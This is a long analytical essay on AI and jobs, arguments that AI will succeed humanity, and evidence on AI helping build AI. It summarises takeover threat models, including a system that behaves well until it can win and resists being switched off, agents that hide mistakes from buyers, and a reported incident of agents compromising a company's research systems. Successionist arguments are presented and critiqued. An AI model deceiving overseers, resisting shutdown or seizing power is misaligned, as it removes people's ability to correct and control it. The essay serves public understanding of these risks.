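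Two other tests are closer to paid work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses tasks written by experienced professionals from 44 occupations. Other professionals compare the model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI published the test, the best model won or tied in a little under half of the comparisons. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as animation and architecture. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the result. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

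Those scores come from 2025 models, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so they don't show what agents can do now. The gap between them is still informative, because at the same date a model could look nearly as good as a professional on one test and almost useless on the other. In GDPval, the model gets a complete brief and produces one piece of work, while a freelance project can involve several kinds of software and many files that have to fit together.

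### Young workers and software engineers

If language models were already replacing people, employment should fall first in the jobs the models do best. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have looked for this in a series of papers known as "Canaries". Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. It did not find a similar effect across the workforce.

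If AI is replacing labour, one would expect to see it among beginners, because much of their work comes with instructions. A fall in their hiring also resembles what happened on farms, where breeding fell before the number of horses did. But AI isn't the only possible cause. Nearly all the jobs exposed to AI are desk jobs, and people can do many of those from home. Employers who found it hard to train beginners remotely may have stopped hiring them, which would produce a similar gap even without language models.

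In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the most publicised evidence of replacement is mostly "AI washing", in which firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. When the payments company Block laid off 4,000 people in February 2026, its founder credited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was in financial trouble. Snap also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, but an activist investor had been demanding savings, and 150 of the jobs were in its augmented-reality division, where one wouldn't expect AI to replace the most workers. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they had installed.

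New York State asks firms to tick a box if automation contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms may have reasons not to tick it. They also point out that layoffs are the wrong measure of AI's effect on jobs, because research finds that AI reduces hiring more than it increases firing. A firm that fires people loses their knowledge, and if it waits a few years, enough will leave on their own.

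Narayanan and Kapoor cite a paper by Federal Reserve economists which found that the number of American software engineers is still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. Over three years, that would leave about 9% fewer jobs. The economists couldn't count engineers who went to work for themselves, so the true effect may be smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as good news for a profession in which AI already writes most of the code. The finding rules out sudden mass replacement so far, but the effect is substantial given that coding agents only recently became good.

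They expect demand for engineers to hold steady, and perhaps to grow, because people will buy much more software as it gets cheaper. They say farming lost its workers because people can only eat so much. Horses don't fit this argument well, because total pulling power on American farms rose more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960, while the part that animals supplied fell by 85%. Growing demand helps a worker only if the machine can't meet it alone, as Jones found with the 30,000 questions.

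Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends on deciding and delivering, the two parts of the job they think people will keep. Even if agents become reliable enough to do those too, they say, societies can still use law and professional norms to keep a person accountable. Horses were in a different position, because their future depended on what farmers found profitable. But this makes the prediction one about politics rather than technology, and a firm or country that chose not to keep a person accountable might have lower costs.

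A commenter on the essay raised a more immediate problem. Junior engineers learn by writing code, the part of the job that agents now do. If firms stop hiring them, there may be too few senior engineers in five years to make the decisions. The Stanford gap is consistent with the start of this process, whatever its cause.

### When experts expect a general substitute

Changing jobs would stop helping workers only if something close to AGI existed. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel about AGI, using a demanding definition: an AI system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives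 by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

These dates may be too late. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The definition is also stricter than replacement would require, since a system could push down wages in most offices without beating a top professional in all of them.

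It leaves out physical work entirely, so even then not everyone would be in the horse's position. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) includes the reply that AI's effects will vary by worker and place. The most common job in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies are based, is home health aide.

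## AI as humanity's successor: who claims it and on what argument

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman with a sheep farm in New Zealand, wrote in a Christchurch newspaper that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He had been reading Darwin and wanted to know what would follow humanity as the ruling form of life.

### From Butler's letter to *Mind Children*

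In *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals. He thought usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals, because owners improve the machines that serve them and scrap the rest. The pocket watch had descended in this way from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler argued that machines were changing far faster than animals and would inevitably surpass them. Machines could hardly reproduce on their own yet, but people built new ones.

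He expected the machines to be kind masters because they would still need people to feed, mend and build them, and so would look after people as farmers look after livestock. At the end of the letter, he called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

It is hard to say how seriously Samuel Butler meant his claim that machines would succeed humanity. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, follows his changes of mind. In 1865 he described machines as extra limbs that had helped make people what they are, but by the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he feared that machines would live off their makers like parasites. This could happen without any machine plotting it, because people think better machines are in their interest and spend heavily on making machines that breed. Alan Turing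 mentioned *Erewhon* in a 1951 radio talk, when he said we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned the idea into a forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people inherit both genes and culture, and that culture has been moving out of our heads into libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to keep it going, but he expected it to pass directly from one generation of machines to the next once robots can maintain, build and improve themselves. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover", a term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who thought that life began as clay crystals and that DNA later displaced them. Like the cultural reading, Moravec's argument starts from knowledge stored outside people, but it predicts a culture without people.

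Moravec estimated the computing power of a human brain at about ten trillion operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2030. A $700 graphics card could do roughly that many in 2017, but there was still no robot that could maintain itself, so computing power evidently wasn't the only thing missing.

### The quarrel over "speciesism"

Moravec looked forward to the takeover, and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly did too. Page and Elon Musk argued about AI at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, though Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which follows a New York Times report, says Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. The word, usually spelled "speciesist", comes from the animal-rights movement, where it means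 someone prejudiced in favour of their own species.

Musk told the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*). Musk had a reason to tell it this way, since he was claiming that he had helped found OpenAI to benefit humanity, as a counterweight to Google. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he lost.

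Both Elon Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark report that Larry Page called Musk a speciesist. Tegmark witnessed an argument between the two men at a party in the Napa Valley and described it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay about industry figures who are untroubled by the idea of AI pushing humanity aside. According to the essay, Tegmark wrote that Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. But the claim that Page said human extinction would be fine rests on Musk's word.

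Musk's position has since become less clear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) reports that many readers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, thought Musk wanted machines to replace people. The post was only one line, and he may have meant something milder. Sam Altman had used the same phrase in a 2017 blog post, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. He guessed that people would either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it, and he preferred the merger.

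### Expecting it, wanting it and fearing it

People who talk about succession tend to conflate the claims that it will happen, that it would be good, and that it would be a catastrophe. Someone can expect it and dread it, or hope for it and doubt that it will happen.

The usual definitions blur the difference between predicting that AI will replace humanity and wanting it to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "extinction doctrine", which predicts that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out or lose power for good. This doctrine combines a forecast with a judgment about the outcome. Vox defines "AI successionists" as people who consider AI our rightful heir and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct as a result. Their view is about what ought to happen, and someone could hold it while thinking such machines are centuries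 away.

In *Handing over humanity*, the biologist Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes someone who expects AI to take over but does not welcome it. An employee of a big AI company told her that he did not want rule by a benevolent AI, but that he could see no other outcome once superintelligence exists, and that it was better than everyone dying. He went from predicting this outcome to concluding that there was nothing to decide, which is odd because he was helping to build the technology.

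### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton thinks succession will happen and encourages people to feel good about it. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from the rewards it gets. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave his argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how the world should be run.
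2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel said he agreed with all four steps and with the conclusion.

The world lacks a common plan, but it can stop a single technology without one. Governments that agreed about little else signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to stop, because those chemicals had affordable substitutes and nobody expected them to provide a military advantage. Sutton therefore has good reason to think that preventing succession would be difficult, but not for his stronger claim.

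"Inevitable" also assumes that nothing could settle the matter the other way. Suppose that each year there is a chance p that someone builds a successor, and a chance q that governments instead agree on a ban that lasts. Whichever happens first decides the outcome, so

chance of succession = p ÷ (p + q)

If p is 2% and q is 1%, the chance of succession is two in three, however long one waits. Succession is certain only if q is zero. Nobody knows either number, but the lack of a common plan today doesn't mean q will always be zero.

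Sutton may not need his claim about understanding intelligence. Developers build language models without knowing how the models do most of what they do, so superintelligence could arrive before a theory of intelligence. That would undermine one of his reasons for welcoming it, though. He describes a transition from an age of replicators, which we can copy without understanding, to an age of designed minds, which we understand and can therefore change. He ranks this transition with the formation of stars and the beginning of life. But developers can copy a language model's weights in minutes and can't explain most of them, which makes language models replicators in his sense.

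The technical half of his step about superintelligence is hard to dispute. Machines surpassed humans at chess and Go, and nobody has given a good reason why human ability should be a limit elsewhere. But whether researchers will stop short of superintelligence depends partly on what governments let them do, so the problem with the opening step arises again here.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that power goes to the most intelligent. The best evidence for it is our own species, which dominates animals that are stronger and faster. Among people, the connection is weaker, and the most intelligent person in a country seldom runs it. Sutton could reply that by intelligence he means the ability to achieve goals, and that whatever is best at achieving goals will tend to acquire the means to achieve them. That seems right, but it makes the outcome depend on what the goals are. A system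 that aims to carry out its owner's wishes would gather resources for its owner, and although that future could be frightening, the owner would hold the power.

The words "or augmented humans" weaken the conclusion further. If people who think with the help of AI count as successors, much of what Sutton predicts could come true while people remain in charge.

Patel argued that calling AI systems our offspring doesn't settle whether to trust them with power, since future humans could turn out to be Nazis too. He suggested giving AI systems good values, as parents do with children, without planning their lives. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone could agree on, but he thought it very important that any change be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, since a change people can't refuse isn't voluntary, even if they agree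 to it.

### Why language models aren't Sutton's successor

The four steps don't mention language models, which Sutton thinks are a dead end. In his view, they imitate what people say and have no goal of their own, so they get no feedback from the world on whether what they said was right. They also don't learn from what happens after they speak. He expects the systems that matter to learn continually from experience, as a squirrel does, and to overtake models built on human writing.

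Someone who cites Sutton as an authority for seeing ChatGPT as the start of a new species has misread him. Fast progress in language models isn't evidence for his forecast either, except as a sign of how much money and talent the field attracts. Patel replied that developers can start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton conceded that a model working on a mathematical proof has, in a way, been given a goal, but he denied that this carries over to the physical world, whose workings a system has to learn by acting in it. If developers prove him wrong about that, his four-step argument, with all its weaknesses, would apply to language models after all.

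### Faggella's "worthy successor"

Sutton says little about which successors would deserve the role. Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, has tried to set criteria. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that one would gladly have it, and not humanity, determine the future of life. Above all, it should be conscious and keep developing new powers and new kinds of value, as living things have done since the first cells. He thinks life itself matters more than any one form it takes, and compares it to a flame that passes from torch to torch.

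Faggella thinks companies are racing towards something that may have neither quality, and he wants international governance to slow them down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) places him among the more nuanced successionists because he explicitly opposes human torment and destruction, but it notes that his position still allows a digital species to replace humanity.

Faggella's standard is hard to apply because there is no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious, so for now it is mainly an argument for waiting. Such a test would have to rule out the future that a character imagines in George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), in which machines outlast us and carry on the delicate business of the world with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Page's charge of speciesism also depends on whether machines are conscious, since preferring people to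 machines might be a prejudice only if the machines can feel.

Even if somebody solved the problem, another objection would remain. In *Should the Future Be Human?* (recorded by the SSC Podcast, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander asks readers to picture an alien fleet coming to wipe out humanity and take over the solar system. Most people would want to fight back without first asking whether the aliens were conscious or had good music. This seems to show that we value our own survival for more than the general qualities on Faggella's list. A committed successionist can call that a bias, but people who love their own children more than cleverer children don't usually think they are making a mistake, and it isn't clear why people who favor their own species should think so either.

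Teslo objects to the loss of self-government. Even the optimistic visions she hears in San Francisco put a kindly machine in charge and leave people little say in their own future. Butler's well-treated livestock were in the same position. Sutton would reply that most people already have almost no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or how their country is run. That is true, but it is a reason to give them more influence rather than to expect them to be content with none.

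Torres thinks the word "successionism" hides the scale of the problem. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) argues that many influential people in Silicon Valley reject a takeover by alien machines but want "posthumans" to replace our species, so long as these are transformed versions of themselves. Torres's earlier essay, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), opens with the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated for a long time when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel eventually said yes, then added that he wanted people to be able to change their whole bodies. Torres compares this with the eugenics of the twentieth century. The comparison is unfair to people who only want to alter themselves, because eugenicists forced their plans on others, but it is fairer to those who would remake the world so that unaltered people have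 no place in it.

### Sudden loss of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI would cause a sudden catastrophe. They say developers choose which behaviour to reward in training, but not the motives that produce it. They compare this to natural selection, which rewarded people for having descendants and gave them a taste for sugar that they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. They expect that training a system to finish hard tasks will make it pursue things persistently, but those things may have little to do with what its makers intended.

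In a weak system this is a nuisance. But a system far more capable than people would, with almost any goal, have reason to gather energy and materials and to stop people from switching it off or building a rival, even if it didn't hate anyone. It could run its own factories, so it wouldn't have Butler's reason for kindness. If it understood its situation, it would behave well until it was sure to win, so its makers might discover the problem only when they could no longer fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the makers would have to get its goals right on the first attempt. They want an international treaty barring anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

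The argument's weakest claim is that developers must succeed on the first attempt. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the argument relies on a sudden jump in ability, perhaps from recursive self-improvement, and that the book hardly argues for such a jump. If systems improve gradually, developers can learn from many failures that kill nobody. The parallel with evolution is also weaker, because developers can examine the inside of a model, or test it and try again, which natural selection couldn't do with people.

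Yudkowsky and Soares answer that, however small the steps, some system has to be the first that could win if it tried. The good behaviour of earlier systems may not carry over to it, because none of them had that chance. This is a real problem for anyone who relies on testing, since a test can miss a dangerous motive. But to conclude that "everyone dies", Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that ordinary training is very likely to produce such a motive.

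### Gradual loss of influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a succession in which no machine rebels. They begin by explaining that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people have explicit control over them, such as through voting, and partly because institutions get weaker if they neglect the people they depend on. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or an idea spreads only if people pass it on.

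AI could remove that dependence one decision at a time. A firm replaces staff because its competitors have. As wages shrink, the state draws more of its revenue from the companies that run the machines and has less reason to respond to its citizens' complaints. Kulveit and his co-authors compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue and can ignore their people. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because rich companies can lobby the state, and the media they pay for can persuade voters that all is well. People could lose the ability to control any of these changes, and perhaps to secure what they need to live.

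This turns Butler's point about kind masters into a warning. It also resembles the argument of *Erewhon*, in which people cause their own decline by pursuing their interests. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) similarly forecasts that any displacement would probably come through slow obsolescence, without violence. But it describes the replacement as more rational and less fallible than we are, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast is meant as a warning or a consolation.

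Critics of Kulveit's account ask why people would let themselves become powerless if their AI systems really did what they were told. Anyone could ask a loyal and very clever adviser whether a policy would have that effect, and what to do about it. Kulveit and his colleagues answer that competition keeps people from acting on such advice. A firm or country that holds back falls behind those that don't, and knowing this doesn't help unless everyone holds back together. This argument is plausible for rival countries but weaker within one country, because a legislature can bind every firm at once, as it does with safety rules.

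Norway is also an exception to the oil comparison, because it was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people are another exception. They do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Institutions can therefore go on serving people whose labour they don't need, at least for a few generations. These examples offer only limited reassurance, because no society has tried to keep its institutions serving a population that contributes nothing they need. Norway still depends on Norwegians for nearly everything except the oil, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire.

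The two fears imply different policies. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the outcome depends entirely on the systems' goals. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that even obedient systems could leave humanity without influence, in which case the remedy must include laws about who owns the systems and who gets a say.

### Suleyman's digital species

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, has described AI as a species to argue for controlling it, not to announce a successor. In a TED talk in April 2024, he proposed that people think of AI as a new kind of digital species, though he asked them not to take this too literally. He thought "tool" was too tame a word for systems that converse, remember and act, and that a more alarming word would make people ask which abilities to withhold, including autonomy, self-replication and self-improvement. He had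 already argued in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) that the great problem with AI is containment, which means keeping a powerful technology under control as it spreads.

The species metaphor is useful in that role, whether or not language models have any of the traits that biologists look for in a species. But a species has interests of its own and a claim to live, so an audience that accepts the word may come to feel that containment is cruel. Suleyman told the same audience that AI systems would become companions to everyone, which could encourage that feeling. By August 2025 he was warning about it himself, writing that companies should avoid building systems that merely seem conscious, because people would start to campaign for their rights.

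In November 2025 he announced that Microsoft would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He contrasted it with an unbounded, highly autonomous system, and gave medicine and clean energy as examples of problems it would solve. His aim had hardly changed since the talk, but he now put people at the centre of the description. He also admitted that nobody knows how to contain a system built to keep getting smarter than its makers. The name is therefore a statement of intent, and keeping the system in people's service would depend on the limits on its autonomy. A competitor that dropped those limits might have the more capable product.

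### Wang's rejection of a "handover"

A year later, in late November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, argued directly against succession in a statement posted soon after the announcement of the Riemann proof. He wrote that superintelligence is arriving, that people could hardly keep control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and that "we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI". He wants technology that gives all humans more agency. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the statement at length.

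Wang accepts part of Sutton's argument. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he thinks researchers have probably solved the scientific problems of making models more capable, and that only know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation remain. But he called it lazy thinking to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that its safety is the only problem left. His view is close to that of Kulveit and his colleagues, who also believe that society could hand itself over to systems that work exactly as intended.

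His technical premise is open to doubt, since the Riemann result is weak evidence about fields where no computer can check the answer. But his case against a handover doesn't depend on superintelligence being close. It would hold equally well if superintelligence were thirty years away, and people would have more time to act on it.

He was vague about what to do. He said the whole industry would probably have to depart from its "default path", but didn't say whether Meta is on it. In a second post he pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model and to Mark Zuckerberg's call for every company to spend the vast majority of its computing power on serving people rather than on self-improving AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, went further, responding to his statement the same day with a call to pause advanced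 AI development and ban superintelligence.

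## AI systems that help build AI systems: evidence on the species comparison

Mustafa Suleyman called AI a digital species but asked his audience not to take the phrase too literally. Biologists can test part of the comparison, because they have worked out what a population needs to evolve by natural selection. Language models meet those requirements, but so do web browsers. Who controls how the models reproduce matters more, and this has become less clear since AI companies started using their models to build the next ones.

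### Variation, heredity and reproduction

The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in 1970. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), the differences must affect how many descendants they leave (differential fitness), and descendants must resemble their parents in those respects (heredity). The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that none of these conditions requires genes or living bodies.

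Language models vary because companies train them in different ways and for different purposes, and customers train some of them further for particular jobs. But the thousands of copies of one model that run on a company's servers are identical, so selection can act only on differences between models.

Models also inherit from earlier models. A developer may start from an earlier model's weights, or have an earlier model write training examples for the new one. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) notes that even a model trained from scratch usually reuses the design and training data that worked last time. But most animals have only two parents, while a language model draws on many sources, including rival companies' published methods and text their models have written on the web. Engineers also make large changes on purpose, whereas most genetic changes are small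 and accidental. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection, though present in the minimal sense, explains less about AI than about animals.

Reproduction is harder to define for a model. It could mean having more running copies or having more successors. A popular model may have many copies but no successors if a company runs it on thousands of servers and then abandons its design. By either measure, some models do better than others, because companies keep developing the models customers pay for and withdraw the rest.

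AI systems that help build AI systems run on chips that people own and power. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service its training runs depended on, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the computing used for reinforcement learning then fell sharply. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model, and Astra's share of the chips fell by 59% in a week. Researchers gave most of that capacity to other models, so total use hardly changed. Tapeworms and dairy cows also depend on other species, so dependence doesn't disqualify something from being a species, but people still decide which models run.

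Hendrycks uses web browsers to show that evolution doesn't need biology. Browsers meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, each version resembles the last, and users spread the ones they like. Internet Explorer lost users until Microsoft issued its final version in 2022 and moved to a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Nobody thinks of Chrome as humanity's successor, so meeting these conditions can't establish much about succession.

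### Why Hendrycks expects selection to favour AI

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to make things selfish. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions, for example, need no malice to kill cubs fathered by other males. The behaviour spread because lions that did it left more cubs.

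Hendrycks argues that competition between firms would act as natural selection on AI. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options, so on average they earn more and other firms copy them. Similarly, if one system is easy to switch off and another has become part of a firm's daily operations, the firm will probably keep the second, even if nobody designed it to be hard to remove. Hendrycks adds that a system can also spread by merely seeming useful. Careful developers can't solve this alone, because less careful ones would outcompete them. AI generations could also be very short, so selection might work much faster than it does in animals.

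His historical evidence is that competition has already led developers to sacrifice some safety. The chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and language models gain abilities that their developers may discover only after release. At each step developers gave up some understanding in return for performance. That is a fair summary, but it is evidence about transparency, and an opaque system needn't be selfish.

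The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, helps to locate the disagreement. If descendants inherit a trait exactly, then

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with number of descendants ÷ average number of descendants

In a simple example, an obedient model scores 1 for obedience and a wilful one scores 0. If customers prefer the obedient model and it leaves three successors to the other's one, the covariance between obedience and number of successors is 0.5, and the average number of successors is 2. Dividing the covariance by that average gives the change in average obedience, which rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. If the wilful model makes more money and leaves the three successors instead, average obedience falls to 0.25. Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions, so Hendrycks's conclusion depends on what the people who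 choose between models reward.

### Selection by buyers as breeding

Boudry and Friederich think the closest parallel is the breeding of domestic animals. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do. Yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing those that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. The usual criterion for domestication is that people control reproduction, and AI meets it because companies decide which models to build, sell and withdraw.

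Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing. This objection seems right, and it leaves a large gap in his argument. But they acknowledge that it doesn't show AI is safe. People breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Breeders also can select only for traits they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". This limit matters more for AI than for dogs, because a customer can see whether a report looks good but may not be able to tell whether it is. An agent that hides its mistakes could then sell better than one that admits them. This is Hendrycks's point about seeming useful, and it applies even when every buyer wants an honest product.

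A model that understood how people were selecting it might also hide traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a model would already have to be selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and correcting it. They accept that a model might acquire dangerous motives in some other way, for instance because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. The breeding reply does not refute this second argument, although Boudry says in an essay for Quillette (2026) that the argument rests on contested assumptions.

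The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have challenged the comparison with breeding. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argue that developers select for intelligence, which affects how easily people can control an AI system, while farmers select for things like milk and fur, which don't affect how easily people can control a cow. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But in his paper with Friederich, he notes that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. Chess programs are therefore weak evidence about agents that have such a conception.

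Müller and his co-authors also say that nobody controls models that anyone can download and modify, so their evolution looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry has a better answer to this point, which is that medieval dog breeds came from thousands of owners who wanted different things, and such variety makes it less likely that everyone ends up with the same kind of animal. His answer would fail if the owners all wanted one thing that happened to favour dangerous traits. Profit could be that thing, since most firms want to make money.

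Both sides accept that blind selection can happen inside a computer, because it happened in a simulation called Tierra. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved that nobody had designed. The two sides disagree about how close present AI development comes to this. Müller and his co-authors point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves over many generations. Boudry notes that an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its score in coding tests that people chose, which makes the system a highly automated breeding programme.

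### What the companies report

Developers are like breeders only as long as they decide what the next model will be like. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic says that each version of Claude could one day build the next without human involvement. If that happened, the comparison with farming would be much weaker, because farm animals do not control their own breeding.

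Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the figure while Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. As with software in general, an increase in code doesn't mean an equal increase in progress.

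In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

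OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

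Running time measures effort, and OpenAI's data on results are more modest. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that an AI classifier judged successful, over half needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, so agents may not account for the whole increase. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Researchers have been asking one another for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding its advice sessions, which resembles what Andy Jones saw at Anthropic.

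Each company measured itself, with methods that outsiders can't check. Both have reasons to make their models look capable, and possibly reasons to make them look alarming, since they want governments to act. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

An outside test had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. Given six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, they did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

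Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge too harshly when someone else answers their question differently. But the result fits quite well with OpenAI's account, in which its "intern" does well-defined tasks while people choose the questions and decide which results to pursue. The companies' figures and the test by Kirgis and colleagues both suggest that agents have taken over much of the engineering but little of the work of directing the research.

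### When self-improvement sustains itself

Even fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues disagree that this is certain. The difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

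They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency. If it doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half as much computing. They then hold the number of human researchers and the supply of chips fixed, and ask how much a 1% gain in efficiency raises the amount of further progress made in a year. This is the strength of the feedback:

feedback strength = (effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of better AI on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI)

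Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If the total is 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1 unless people add more researchers or chips. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the effect of past discoveries alone is well below 1.

Suppose, for example, that the effect of past discoveries is 0.4 and the effect of better algorithms on AI is 0.8. If the effect of better AI on research is 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. If AI becomes twice as helpful to researchers, so that this effect is 1.0, the total is 1.2. Starting from a first doubling that takes a year, the next ones would take:

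| Doubling of efficiency | Feedback strength 0.8 | Feedback strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
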